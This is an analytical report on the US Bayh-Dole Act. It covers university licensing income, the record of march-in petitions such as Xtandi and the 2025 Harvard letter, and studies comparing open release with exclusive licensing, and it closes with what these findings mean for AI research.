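Most universities have no such winner, but they still have to pay staff and patent lawyers. In a 2013 study for the Brookings Institution, Walter Valdivia estimated that more than 80 per cent of universities did not earn enough from licensing to cover these costs. A licensing office that loses money may still serve the public well if it gets inventions used. But a university that hopes to profit has reason to focus on the few inventions that might earn a fortune.

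Licensees receive far more revenue than universities do. In a 2012 survey by AUTM, the technology transfer association, universities reported that licensees had sold $36.8 billion of products and paid $657.7 million in royalties, or about 1.8 per cent. If a university gave the inventor a third of its royalties, the inventor got at most 60 cents per $100 of sales. Licensees kept the rest, but had to pay for development, manufacturing and failed products, so these figures don't show how much profit they made, if any.

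AUTM's *Driving the Innovation Economy* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of university licences go to start-ups and small companies. This figure counts licences, not sales, so it does not show that small companies receive most of the money.

### Stanford and Google's PageRank

Google is an example of how a university can profit from software without collecting royalties. As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1990s, Larry Page devised PageRank, a method that ranks a web page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. The National Science Foundation helped fund the project. Stanford patented the method and licensed it exclusively to Google, which Page founded with fellow student Sergey Brin.

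Pressman, Planting and colleagues (2022) report in *Economic Contributions of University/Nonprofit Inventions in the United States* that the licence gave Stanford shares in Google and apparently no running royalty, which would have risen with sales. Stanford received about 1.8 million shares and had sold them by 2005 for about $336 million. Google's parent company now takes in more than that every day. The federal government got no shares, only its usual licence and tax revenue.

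Inside Higher Ed's *Google, Brought to You by the Bayh-Dole Act* (2026) lists the search engine among the discoveries the Act made possible. The Act gave Stanford a clear right to license PageRank exclusively, which may have helped Google attract investors and kept competitors from using the patented method. But Stanford had run a licensing office since 1970, before the Act passed, and Page and Brin described PageRank in published papers. Without a patent, Google and its rivals could all have used the method. Google also needed data centres, engineers and a way to sell advertising, the kind of complementary assets Teece considers decisive. The case shows that a university can make a great deal of money under the Act, but not that Google would have failed without it.

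### The 2026 estimate of $3.3 trillion

The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Measuring the Impact of American Innovation* (September 2026) gives a much broader estimate of the benefits of licensing. It estimates that between 1996 and 2025, university and nonprofit inventions that had benefited from federal funding contributed as much as $3.3 trillion to gross output and $1.7 trillion to gross domestic product (GDP). They also supported up to 7.6 million job-years (one job-year is one job lasting one year).

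Gross output adds up sales at every stage of production. If a chemical company sells an ingredient to a drug maker, the ingredient's price counts once as the chemical company's output and again as part of the drug's price. GDP counts only the value each company adds, so $1.7 trillion is the more meaningful figure.

The firm Vital Transformation did the analysis. In its account of the launch, the Bayh-Dole Coalition does not say who paid for the study, but it has a clear interest in the result. The coalition advertised the study in advance in its *Bayh-Dole Bulletin* as an answer to people who want to replace the law. Its members include the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, according to Bio.News' *Bayh-Dole Coalition celebrates, protects Act promoting innovation*. The study also builds on the 2022 model that Pressman and colleagues prepared for BIO and AUTM.

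Universities report their running royalties to AUTM but do not usually report their licensees' sales, so the model estimates those sales by assuming an average royalty rate. If a university received $10 million, its licensees must have sold $500 million of products at a 2 per cent rate, but only $200 million at 5 per cent. The 2022 version then removes products that companies probably made abroad, which leaves between 75 and 82 per cent of sales. It uses national statistics to estimate the jobs and value that these sales supported, including some at suppliers.

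The estimate depends heavily on the assumed royalty rate. Pressman and colleagues estimated a contribution to GDP of between $333 billion and $1 trillion for 1996 to 2020. The high figure is based on a rate of 2 per cent, and the low one on a rate of 5 per cent and slightly less production in the United States. The survey average of 1.8 per cent supports the high figure, although it comes only from universities that answered the question. The coalition's figures also appear to be upper estimates, since it gives them as "as much as".

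The upper estimate of gross output rose by $1.4 trillion, from $1.9 trillion to $3.3 trillion, but Palmer reports that the five added years contributed at most $577 billion. Inflation probably explains most of the rest, because the 2022 study used 2012 prices. The job figures, which inflation does not affect, fit this explanation. The earlier study estimated up to 6.5 million job-years, and the five added years contributed just over one million.

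Even perfect sales data would not show what the Act achieved. Pressman and colleagues assume that licensed products took no sales from other products. If patients switch from an older drug to a licensed one, the model counts every sale of the new drug without subtracting the lost sales of the old one. It also counts the full price of a product even if the university's invention was a minor part of it.

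A more basic problem is that the model doesn't account for what would have happened without the Act. Suppose companies sold $500 million of licensed products, but would have sold $400 million if agencies had owned the patents or researchers had just published their methods. The Act would have added $100 million of sales, but the model would start from the full $500 million. Its estimate would be the same if the Act had added nothing or if every product had depended on it. The model may also include inventions that had no federal funding, since the 2022 version uses universities' royalties regardless of who funded the research.

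Pressman and colleagues consider their figures too low, because some universities do not answer the survey and some licences have no running royalty. The model leaves out Google's sales, for example. Their point is fair for sales linked to university inventions. It also suggests that the method would miss much of the value of AI research, since they find that licences without royalties are common in information technology. But even if the figures are too low for those sales, they could still exaggerate how much the Act caused.

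### Patenting, use and fair shares

Universities patent much more than they did in 1980. Morriss and Meiners report 390 university patents for that year. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science, cites 6,437 for 2024, a figure from AUTM's survey, which is voluntary and probably misses some. The Act contributed to this growth, most clearly by encouraging universities with little experience to start patenting. But it accounts for only part of the increase, because patenting at leading universities was already growing, and biotechnology and patent law both changed at about the same time.

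The evidence that the Act increased the use of research is weaker. The Act probably increased the use of some inventions that needed costly development, especially drugs, because it made exclusive rights easier for companies to obtain. But the studies do not show how much of the research would have been used anyway. Licensing is also only one way for research to reach industry. According to the National Academies, companies' research managers rarely rank patents and licences among the most important ways they learn from universities. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, so it is a poor guide to AI methods that companies can copy from a paper and test quickly.

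More sales would not show that the gains are fairly divided. The economist Dean Baker argues in Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (2026) that industry has made trillions of dollars in profit from publicly funded research, mostly on prescription drugs. He proposes that the government also pay for drug development and clinical trials, and let any manufacturer sell the resulting drugs. He expects public health programmes to pay close to 90 per cent less for these drugs, and the savings could soon cover the cost of developing and testing them.

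Companies can reply that they pay for most of the development and bear the losses when products fail. The public can't judge whether their share is reasonable without knowing what each licensee spent and earned, including on failures. Nobody can work this out from universities' royalty income, and the invention reports that agencies collect are confidential. The available figures show that a few universities and inventors have earned large sums, that most licensing offices have not, and that the Treasury depends on taxes for its return.

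## Why has the government never used march-in rights?

March-in is the main remedy in the Bayh-Dole Act when a licensee leaves an invention unused or charges more than the public can pay. The funding agency can require the patent's owner or exclusive licensee to license someone else on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. Since 1980 agencies have received about a dozen petitions to march in, most of them about the price of a drug or other medical technology. According to GAO, the agencies rejected all of them.

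### Four grounds and a long procedure

An agency needs only one of four grounds, which the Congressional Research Service's *March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2016) sets out along with the rules on appeals:

| Ground | Example | Does an appeal hold up the licence? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has not taken effective steps towards "practical application", and is not expected to within a reasonable time | A company takes an exclusive licence to a training method and never uses it | Yes |
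| The owner and licensees do not reasonably satisfy a health or safety need | The only maker of a patented vaccine cannot produce enough in an epidemic | Not automatically |
| They do not reasonably meet a requirement for public use in federal regulations | A regulation requires a patented safety device that the owner supplies to few buyers | Yes |
| The agreement to manufacture in the United States is missing, or the exclusive licensee has broken it | A licensee makes the product abroad without a waiver | Not automatically |

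Under the federal regulations, an agency that thinks it has grounds to march in must first write to the owner and ask for informal comments. The owner has 30 days to reply. The agency then has 60 days to drop the matter or open a formal proceeding, with a notice that states the facts and the field in which it might require a licence. The owner gets another 30 days to object. If the objection raises a genuine dispute about the facts, the agency must hold a hearing, where the owner can bring lawyers and witnesses. The head of the agency has 90 days after that to decide. If the agency misses that deadline, the proceeding lapses and the agency cannot march in on the same facts again.

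These periods add up to seven months, not counting the hearing. The owner, the inventor or an exclusive licensee can then appeal to the Court of Federal Claims. If an appeal holds up the licence, nobody receives one until all appeals are over, which could mean waiting for the Supreme Court. Legal scholars Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg object that this tolerance for delay makes little sense when the law's own test is whether the owner acted "within a reasonable time".

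The Act gives petitioners no matching right of appeal, so an agency can end the matter by sending a refusal letter. If it grants the petition, it has to prepare for years of litigation.

### CellPro, Norvir and Xtandi

CellPro, a small American company, sold a device that separated stem cells from bone marrow for use in cancer treatment. Johns Hopkins University held patents on the underlying technique, and its licensees were developing a rival device. CellPro had turned down a licence, and a court found that it infringed the patents. In 1997 CellPro asked NIH to march in. One of the company's lawyers was Birch Bayh, the former senator who had co-written the Act.

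CellPro argued that its device was the only one approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so patients would suffer if the patent owner forced it off the market. NIH accepted that no other approved device existed, but noted that Johns Hopkins and its licensees had not tried to stop CellPro's sales immediately and were making reasonable efforts to bring out their own product. It also worried about how "forced attempts to influence the marketplace for the benefit of a single company" would affect other investors. The refusal is easy to defend, since patients could still get the device and CellPro was asking the government to rescue it from a lawsuit it had lost.

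The dispute over Norvir was about price. Doctors often prescribe this HIV drug in small doses to strengthen other HIV drugs, and NIH had supported some of the research behind it. Its maker, Abbott Laboratories, raised the American price about fivefold in December 2003. The petitioners, who included members of Congress, argued that a drug at such a price was not available to the public on reasonable terms. Abbott argued that it had done what the Act requires of an owner or licensee by developing the drug and putting it on sale.

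NIH agreed with Abbott in 2004. It called march-in an "extraordinary remedy" and an inappropriate way to control prices, a matter it left to Congress. A second petition in 2012 proposed that NIH march in whenever Americans paid more for the drug than people in other high-income countries. NIH replied that such a price difference did not meet any of the four grounds.

Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, came from research at the University of California under grants from the Army and NIH. In 2016 petitioners put its average wholesale price at $129,269 a year. Members of Congress who supported them wrote that it sold for $39,000 in Japan and Sweden and $30,000 in Canada. NIH declined to investigate, because sales were rising and it saw no evidence of a shortage.

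In March 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, refused another petition, filed in 2021. It said that the drug was already widely available, and that march-in would not be an effective way to lower the price, given the length of the proceedings and the time left on the patents. The government was partly responsible for the second problem, because HHS had taken more than a year to answer this petition and nearly seven years of patent life had passed since NIH's refusal in June 2016.

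NIH also declined to use march-in rights during an actual shortage. In 2010 Genzyme could not make enough Fabrazyme, a treatment for the rare Fabry disease, and petitioners asked NIH to open the patents to other manufacturers. NIH refused because Genzyme was working hard to fix the shortage and no competitor was likely to win FDA approval before it did. If NIH was right, a licence would not have ended the shortage any sooner. The case suggests that march-in works poorly in an emergency unless a competitor is almost ready to supply the product.

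### Does "reasonable terms" include the price?

The dispute over drug prices is about how to read the Act's definition of practical application. The owner must show that people are using the invention and that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". In a 2001 law review article, Peter Arno and Michael Davis argued that Congress had already passed a price control with these words. Bayh and his co-sponsor Robert Dole answered in the Washington Post that the law does not refer to a reasonable price, and that the government can step in only when a company has failed to commercialize the invention.

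The senators' account is narrower than their Act, which has three other grounds for march-in. In ordinary English, the terms of a sale include its price. But the senators have a point about the structure of the law, because the first ground is whether the owner has taken effective steps to bring an invention into use, which is an odd way to describe a limit on prices. No court has ruled on whether price can justify march-in, because no agency has ever marched in and given an owner a decision to appeal.

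Two administrations tried to settle, through regulation or guidance, whether price can justify march-in. In January 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed a rule against marching in on the basis of price alone. It received more than 81,000 comments and, after a change of president, dropped the provision. In December 2023 it published draft guidance that would let agencies consider price under the first two grounds for march-in.

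The draft would not bind any agency, and it did not define an unreasonable price. Only two of its eight hypothetical cases dealt with price. One was about water purification and the other about respiratory masks, and both were set in a public health emergency. None of the three drug development cases dealt with price, although drug prices had prompted most of the public debate.

GAO counted 51,762 comments for or against the draft, and about 91 per cent were in favour. This is weaker evidence of public opinion than it appears, because 98 per cent of the comments copied one of nine templates, and 42,587 copied the same template in favour. Of the 1,022 comments that people wrote themselves, 64 per cent were in favour.

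All 52 university comments were opposed. Most warned that companies would avoid federally funded inventions if an agency could later object to the price, and 32 mentioned the effect on their licensing offices' income. Universities know this market well, but they also have money at stake.

Opponents of march-in have one historical example. In 1989 NIH began to require "reasonable pricing" in research agreements and licences for drugs. According to *The Misuse of the Bayh-Dole Act*, a paper from George Mason University's law school, the agreements collapsed, and NIH withdrew the condition in 1995. The episode is evidence that companies dislike open-ended price terms. It is a weaker guide to the effects of march-in, because the condition applied to every company that signed, while march-in would affect only a few products after an investigation.

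Some officials at the agencies that helped draft the guidance disagreed with including price. NIST revised the text in August 2024, but by December 2025 it had no timeline for finishing it, citing the new administration's priorities and too little agreement among agencies. The American Institute of Physics reported in October 2025 that the Trump administration had not rescinded the draft.

### When a product has several patents

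Even an agency determined to cut prices could use march-in rights to do so for only a few drugs. A drug often has several patents, which may cover the molecule, the way of making it and the form in which patients take it. One study put the average at 3.5 per drug in 2005. An agency can march in only on patents that came from federally funded research. If only one of a drug's three patents came from such research, a competitor with a march-in licence to it would still infringe the other two.

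GAO describes a study of all 883 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1985 to 2022. Only 68 had at least one patent that disclosed federal funding, and only 18, or 2 per cent of the 883, had that disclosure on every patent. The study assumed that march-in could lower prices to generic levels only for those 18. HHS researchers found a similar pattern among 63 products whose federally funded patents were still in force, 50 of which also had other patents.

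The figure of 18 could be slightly too low, because some patents fail to disclose federal support, or too high, because some that do disclose it don't cover subject inventions. A licence to one important patent might also help a competitor that can design around the rest. But the estimate undercuts the strongest claims on both sides, because marching in could not have solved the problem of American drug prices or threatened most of the drug industry.

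Nobody has done the same count for computing. GAO found 129,643 patents that disclosed federal funding and had application dates from 2000 to 2024, of which 13,720, or roughly one in ten, were in computer technology. GAO found no study of how many patents a typical product has outside the drug industry, or how often federal and private patents are mixed.

### The Commerce Department and Harvard's patents

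The government came closest to using march-in rights in 2025, in a case that did not involve a petition. On 8 August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Harvard University that his department was starting a comprehensive review of the university's federally funded inventions. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* summarises the letter as accusing Harvard of reporting inventions late, neglecting the preference for American manufacturing and failing to bring inventions into use.

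*From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, distinguishes two threats in the letter. The government could use march-in rights to license Harvard's inventions to third parties, or it could take title to any invention that Harvard had failed to report or claim on time. The second threat may be more serious for a university, because an agency can act on a missed deadline without showing that anyone went without the invention. Regulators had removed a time limit on this power during Trump's first term.

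Lutnick gave Harvard four weeks to list every patent from federal grants and explain how each was used. According to The Standard's *Harvard patents targeted by Trump administration*, the university held more than 5,800 patents in 2024, though not all from federal research, and had more than 900 technology licences. By comparison, the Xtandi petitions concerned three patents on one drug.

The department's legal position on march-in looked weak. Only the agency that funded the research can use the power, so HHS, not Commerce, would decide for an invention from an NIH grant. The letter also named no product that was scarce or overpriced.

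The letter's timing suggested another motive. In April 2025 Harvard had rejected the administration's demands for oversight of its hiring, admissions and governance, and sued after the government began freezing billions of dollars in research money. *Harvard Weathers a Year of Turmoil* (2026), in the independent alumni publication Harvard Magazine, describes the wider campaign as an attempt to make an example of the university. The Stanford law professor Lisa Ouellette told Higher Ed Dive that the letter offered no legal theory and that a political motivation seemed clear.

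The letter drew criticism from both sides of the debate over drug prices. Justin Mendoza of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, who wants agencies to march in on overpriced drugs, thought it looked like an abuse of the Act and compared the power to "a pretty big stick". Brian O'Shaughnessy, board chair of the Bayh-Dole Coalition and an opponent of price-based march-in, warned that it would make companies warier of licensing from any university. The administration's defenders can fairly answer that agencies have neglected these duties for decades, and that a university that breaks the rules should still face enforcement even if the government dislikes it for other reasons. The coalition accepted in its statement that the government must enforce the law, but asked it to do so evenly.

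The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced an outcome. GAO reported in February 2026 that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. The law firm Hogan Lovells considers it uncertain whether the stricter approach will last (*Renewed focus on Bayh-Dole and federally funded inventions*, 2026). The government's larger conflict with Harvard continues. On 2 November 2026 a judge dismissed the government's lawsuit for Harvard's admissions records (Rahman, *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*, 2026), but the government may file it again.

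A discretionary power can therefore do harm even if no one formally uses it. Harvard had to account for its patents at short notice, and companies considering a Harvard licence had a new reason to hesitate. Because the standards are vague, NIH could refuse petitions for decades and another department could threaten thousands of patents at once.

This complicates a proposal, discussed by the Congressional Research Service, to take march-in decisions away from the funding agencies. Officials at those agencies may hope for jobs in industry, and some are inventors on the patents in question, so a separate body might be more willing to act. But if one department controlled march-in for all federally funded research, it could put pressure on a university's entire portfolio.

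### Has the threat kept licensees diligent?

Congress gave agencies march-in rights to protect the public, but agencies have found a reason to refuse every time. One interpretation is that march-in has failed. Another is that licensees develop inventions promptly because they know an agency could intervene. Several people told GAO that march-in authority is valuable for this leverage.

The evidence on price favours the first reading. Petitioners cited a price of about $129,000 a year for Xtandi in 2016, and by 2022 the drug cost some American patients around $190,000. These figures may not be directly comparable, but repeated petitions did not bring the price down to foreign levels. NIH had said in 2004 that march-in rights were the wrong tool for lowering prices, so companies had little reason to fear them.

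It is harder to judge whether the threat stops companies from shelving inventions. People have filed only a dozen petitions, compared with some 130,000 patents. This could mean that licensees behave well, that people see no point in petitioning, or that they never learn an invention has been shelved, because the reports on what licensees do with inventions are confidential.

Licensees also have other reasons to be diligent. They usually want to earn money from their licences, and university contracts set deadlines for developing and selling the invention. An official at one university told GAO that it rarely has to remind licensees of these deadlines, and that it ends the licence if a company misses them. If most contracts work this way, universities may be securing the diligence that supporters of the second reading credit to march-in.

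The opponents' own argument that even a small risk of march-in would frighten investors gives that reading some support. If companies are so sensitive to the risk, some of them should also be taking care to avoid it. But the warnings are mostly about a new power over prices, so they are weak evidence of how companies regard the old power over neglected inventions.

A good test would compare federally funded inventions with privately funded ones from the same university, in the same field and under similar contracts. Only the federally funded inventions are subject to march-in, so if the threat matters, companies should bring them to market sooner or abandon fewer of them. Researchers could make part of this comparison using the dates of first sale in the confidential reports, if agencies gave them access.

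A second test is to compare the two groups of inventions before and after the December 2023 draft and the Harvard letter, each of which made march-in seem more likely. Suppose that before the draft, companies put 30 per cent of the inventions in each group on sale within five years, and that afterwards the rate rose to 35 per cent for the federally funded group alone. That would support the idea that the threat makes companies more diligent. If universities signed fewer licences for federally funded inventions while other licences held steady, that would support the warnings about investment. Both could happen together. Letters and emails from licence negotiations might also show that a company changed its plans after someone mentioned march-in.

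Without such studies, the most defensible view is that march-in has failed to control prices and has an unknown effect on neglect.

### The consequences for AI

March-in would work even less well for AI inventions than it does for drugs. A successful drug can sell for many years under the same patents, so a licence granted three years late may still be worth having. A method of training language models may be out of date by then. If a company took an exclusive licence to the professor's cheaper training method and never used it, the agency would first have to wait until the delay became unreasonable. The procedure would then take months, and an appeal would delay the licence further.

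Rapid progress also reduces the harm in some cases, because one shelved patent matters less if better methods appear every year. Competitors can often find another way to get the same result. The delay would do the most harm if a patented technique, such as a test for a dangerous ability in a new generation of models, had no good substitute during the short period when people needed it. An agency could then invoke health or safety needs, a ground on which an appeal doesn't automatically hold up the licence. That might succeed, but no agency has marched in on this ground, even for a medicine.

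The government would not need march-in to run such a test itself, because it already has a free licence for its own use. Under a separate law, it can also use any other American patent without permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. March-in matters when an agency wants to let other AI companies use the technique on their own models.

Even then, a march-in licence, like the government's own licence, would cover only the patent. That is often enough for a drug company, which can work out how to make a molecule from the published patent and its own tests, but an AI company might also need the code, data or weights. March-in would have no effect on a model trained with public money and protected only by secrecy.

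Agencies may also fund AI research through agreements that don't include march-in rights. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Thomas Woodson (2026) points out in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* that some agencies increasingly use "other transaction" agreements, which the Bayh-Dole Act does not cover. Under these agreements, the government and the company negotiate the rights to inventions case by case. An agency could negotiate access to code and weights that starts on a fixed date or is triggered automatically, so that access doesn't depend on a later judgement about what is reasonable. But it could also give up more rights than the Act would have allowed, and it has to agree to the terms before anyone knows what the research will produce.

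## Does open release lead to more use than licensing?

March-in rights can widen access after a licence has kept people out. A funder could instead require open release at the start, so that anyone may use a result without negotiating. To test whether this leads to more use, economists have looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event opens up some results and leaves similar ones closed, for reasons that have little to do with how promising the results are. The best examples come from genetics and patent lawsuits, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

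### Celera's genes

In the 1990s and early 2000s, two rival teams sequenced human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a company formed in 1998, published a draft in 2001 but restricted its use by contract. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research but could not pass it on, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

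Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with genes that the public project released in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for each public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the public genes.

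These gaps exaggerate the harm, because part of the public project had concentrated on genes of known medical importance. Williams also followed the same genes over time, and found that research on them rose in the first year after Celera's restrictions ended and stayed higher. She then compared Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with those it reached in 2003. This comparison is the fairest of the three, because the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it became free. Scientists soon published at similar rates on both groups, but knowledge of the genes restricted for longer remained about a year behind. Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

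This estimate measures the harm from the restrictions, not from Celera itself. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera appeared, so the company may have sped up genetic research overall. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better than exclusive rights. For example, the government could have paid Celera to put its genes in the public domain.

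Gene patents seem to have done much less harm than Celera's contracts. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. It also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are, which make the outcome partly a matter of luck. On average, a patent had no important effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. A few aggressively enforced patents could still have done harm.

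### DuPont's mice

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox, which lets scientists switch off a gene in chosen tissues of a laboratory mouse, and on the OncoMouse, which carries a gene that makes it prone to cancer. Academic users often had to buy costly licences, report to DuPont every year and accept its claims on what they later discovered. The Scientist's *Ongoing Battle Over Transgenic Mice* describes how the biologist Klaus Rajewsky, who had never considered patenting the mouse he made, had to fill out a DuPont form whenever a colleague asked for the mouse.

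DuPont relaxed these terms in agreements with NIH in 1998 and 1999. Academics received a free licence that gave DuPont no claim on their later discoveries, and they could order the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier. DuPont could still charge for commercial uses, according to NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement*.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked 2,171 types of mouse to the papers that first described them. Scientists who use one of these mice normally cite its paper, so citations are a record of use. The agreements covered 130 of the mice. Most of the others were "knock-out" mice, which scientists make with a technique that the agreements did not affect.

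After a two-year lag for new experiments to reach print, citations to the newly accessible mice were 30 per cent higher than expected from the comparison group. The effect grew from 22 per cent in the next three years to 43 per cent afterwards. Much of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited a given mouse before rose by 38 per cent, while the 13 per cent rise among earlier users could have been chance. Researchers also used the mice to study new subjects. A laboratory may not pay a large fee to test an unusual idea that will probably fail, but it may test the idea if access is cheap.

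Openness could in theory discourage people from making new mice, since others can profit from their work. Murray and colleagues point to an opposite effect, because openness also lets more people find an idea and develop it. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that someone else will develop an inventor's idea, which would earn the inventor $25 million. If openness cuts the inventor's share to $20 million but raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected reward rises from $10 million to $12 million. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published study, reports that the agreements did not seem to inhibit the creation of new mice.

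The study is mostly about universities, because 97.5 per cent of the citing papers had at least one author at a public institution. It cannot show whether open access led to more medicines. The agreements changed the legal terms and also made the mice easier to obtain, so some of the effect may be due to better supply.

### Patents that courts struck down

The evidence closest to computing comes from the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges are more likely than others to strike patents down, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses this chance to estimate what happens when a technology becomes free, in a sample of 1,357 decisions. Inventors still have to cite a relevant patent after a court has struck it down,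 so citations can again measure later work.

Citations rose by about 50 per cent on average. The increase began only after two years. Publicity alone would have had a quicker effect, so the delay suggests that new inventors were entering the field and needed time. Some inventors may have switched from similar technologies to the one that had become free, but Galasso and Schankerman estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the increase.

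The effect was limited to computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (including biotechnology), with none found in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. A repeat of the test using applications for regulatory approval and clinical trials showed the same contrast between medical devices and drugs. A computer or a medical device may combine many inventions with different owners, so a developer has more licences to negotiate and more negotiations that could fail. The whole effect came from more small firms building on patents that large firms had owned.

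This finding supports openness in AI more directly than the genetics studies do, but only for patents litigated to appeal, which rarely cover worthless inventions. Even in this sample, most patents showed no clear blocking effect. Striking down a patent also differs from never granting it, because by the time of the ruling the owner has already made the invention and may have used the patent to raise money from investors.

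### Why contracts may block more than patents

The studies agree more than they first appear to. Others can read a patent even if they have no right to use the invention, and many owners never enforce their rights. For example, the technique behind knock-out mice was patented too, but the University of Utah did not enforce the patent, so scientists could use the mice freely. By contrast, people had to accept the owner's terms before they could use Celera's database or the living animals DuPont controlled. The owners of the patents in the court study had spent heavily on lawsuits, so competitors had good reason to take those patents seriously.

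This explanation is plausible, but the studies do not prove it. Celera was also applying for gene patents, most of which it never received. Some companies may have avoided its genes because they feared future patents, so Williams's estimate may include the effect of that fear as well as the effect of the contracts.

In principle, no restriction should block a profitable project, because the owner and the user can agree to share the gains. Williams uses the drug company Pfizer to show why they may not. Suppose Pfizer could develop a diagnostic test for $6 million and sell it for $10 million, but needed a licence from Celera. If Pfizer negotiates before spending anything, it can refuse any deal that wouldn't cover its costs. If it negotiates afterwards, it has already spent the $6 million, and Celera can demand most of the $10 million. Pfizer may foresee this and drop the project. An early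 agreement would solve the problem, but one study found that companies had signed only 23 per cent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals that early. Pfizer may not want to reveal its plans, and Celera may not believe what Pfizer says about its costs.

Model weights on a company's private servers are more like Celera's database than a published gene patent, because outsiders cannot study or adapt the model without the company's permission, even if the company holds no patents.

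### The case for exclusive rights

All these studies begin with something that others can already build on. Many university inventions are at a much earlier stage. Jensen and Thursby, in *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (2001), surveyed American universities and found that 88 per cent of the inventions the universities licensed needed further development, and 71 per cent needed the inventor's help. When a company buys the rights to an unfinished invention, the inventor may be the only person who knows how to finish it.

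A professor whose invention is licensed may prefer to start new research rather than help the company develop it. If the company pays a fixed fee of $100,000, the professor gets their share whether or not the product works, and the company cannot easily check how hard the professor is trying. If the professor receives a share of sales instead, they gain by spending months on the dull work of making the invention reliable. Jensen and Thursby conclude that most university inventions are not developed unless the inventor's income depends on the licensee's output. Openly publishing the invention would not give the professor this reason to help.

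A company that licenses a university invention also has to commit to developing it. Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing warns the university's researchers that a typical early invention requires significant investment and carries technical and market risks. A company may be willing to take those risks only if its rivals cannot develop the same invention.

Galasso and Schankerman explain why with a simple model. Suppose a product would cost $9 million to develop and be worth $10 million to the firm that patents it. A single firm would make $1 million. If two firms tried, each would have an even chance of getting the patent and would expect to lose $4 million. If they cannot coordinate, each does best to invest only 20 per cent of the time, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that nobody develops the product. The owner of a patent on the underlying invention could prevent this by licensing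 only one firm, which could then invest without the risk of losing the product patent to the other.

But the patent owner has to know roughly what the product is worth. Suppose its value is equally likely to be $10 million or $15 million, and only the firms know which. They would pay a fee of up to $1 million if it is worth $10 million, and up to $6 million if it is worth $15 million. The owner asks for $6 million because that earns $3 million on average, compared with $1 million from the lower fee. Half the time, the firms refuse and the product isn't developed. Without a patent, the chance of development would average 66 per cent, because firms are much more willing to compete for a $15 million product. The same patent can therefore make development more or less likely, depending on what the owner and the firms know about each other.

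Drugs are the obvious case for exclusive rights because they are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Consistent with this, the court study found no blocking effect for drugs. The argument still applies to publicly funded research, because a grant may pay for the discovery but rarely pays for the years of development that follow.

The argument also has limits. The survey's respondents were licensing offices, which have an interest in licensing being seen as valuable. A non-exclusive licence can also tie the inventor's income to sales, so the need for the inventor's help does not by itself justify exclusivity. Much university research never becomes a product of its own. The National Academies observe that academic work rarely yields prototypes for companies to develop, but it does improve the methods companies use in their own laboratories. Many AI techniques improve methods in this way,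 and companies can often test them so quickly that they do not need protection from competitors first.

### Gene splicing and the Apache web server

The Cohen-Boyer patents show how widely a technique can be used under non-exclusive licences. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to move genes from one organism into another. Companies later used the technique to produce human insulin in bacteria. The research had federal support, and Stanford handled the patents under arrangements NIH had made with universities before the Bayh-Dole Act.

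Stanford offered any company a licence to the Cohen-Boyer patents, at first for about $10,000 a year plus a small royalty on products. Academic researchers paid nothing. *Lessons from the Commercialization of the Cohen-Boyer Patents* (Feldman et al., 2007) counts 468 licensees and 2,442 products, with sales of about $35 billion. The universities earned $255 million, or about 73 cents for every $100 of sales.

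Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan argue that such a useful technique was unlikely to be neglected, so the patents raised money for the universities but also made development more expensive. Defenders reply that the technology helped create the American biotechnology industry. That is good evidence that the technology was valuable, but it doesn't show that companies needed the patents, since a non-exclusive licence didn't protect them from competition. The better defence of Stanford is that its fees were low enough that they deterred few companies, and that it spent the money on research and education.

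The Apache web server, a program that sends a website's pages to its visitors, spread under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the code without paying or negotiating. It began as a server that Rob McCool wrote at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a federally funded centre at the University of Illinois. The centre gave away the source code, and after McCool left in 1994, website operators who depended on it began to exchange fixes and improvements. They released the combined version as Apache in 1995, and within about a year it was the most popular web server in the world.

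In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache*, Greenstein and Nagle (2014) used the price of comparable commercial software to estimate that the copies of the Apache web server in use in the United States were worth between $2 billion and $12 billion. Almost none of that value appears in ordinary economic statistics because nobody paid for the copies.

| | Cohen-Boyer patents | Apache |
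|---|---|---|
| Terms | Non-exclusive licence for any company; free for academics | Free source code for everyone |
| Licence income | $255 million | None |
| Use | 468 licensees and 2,442 products | About 70 per cent of websites at its peak in 2005 |
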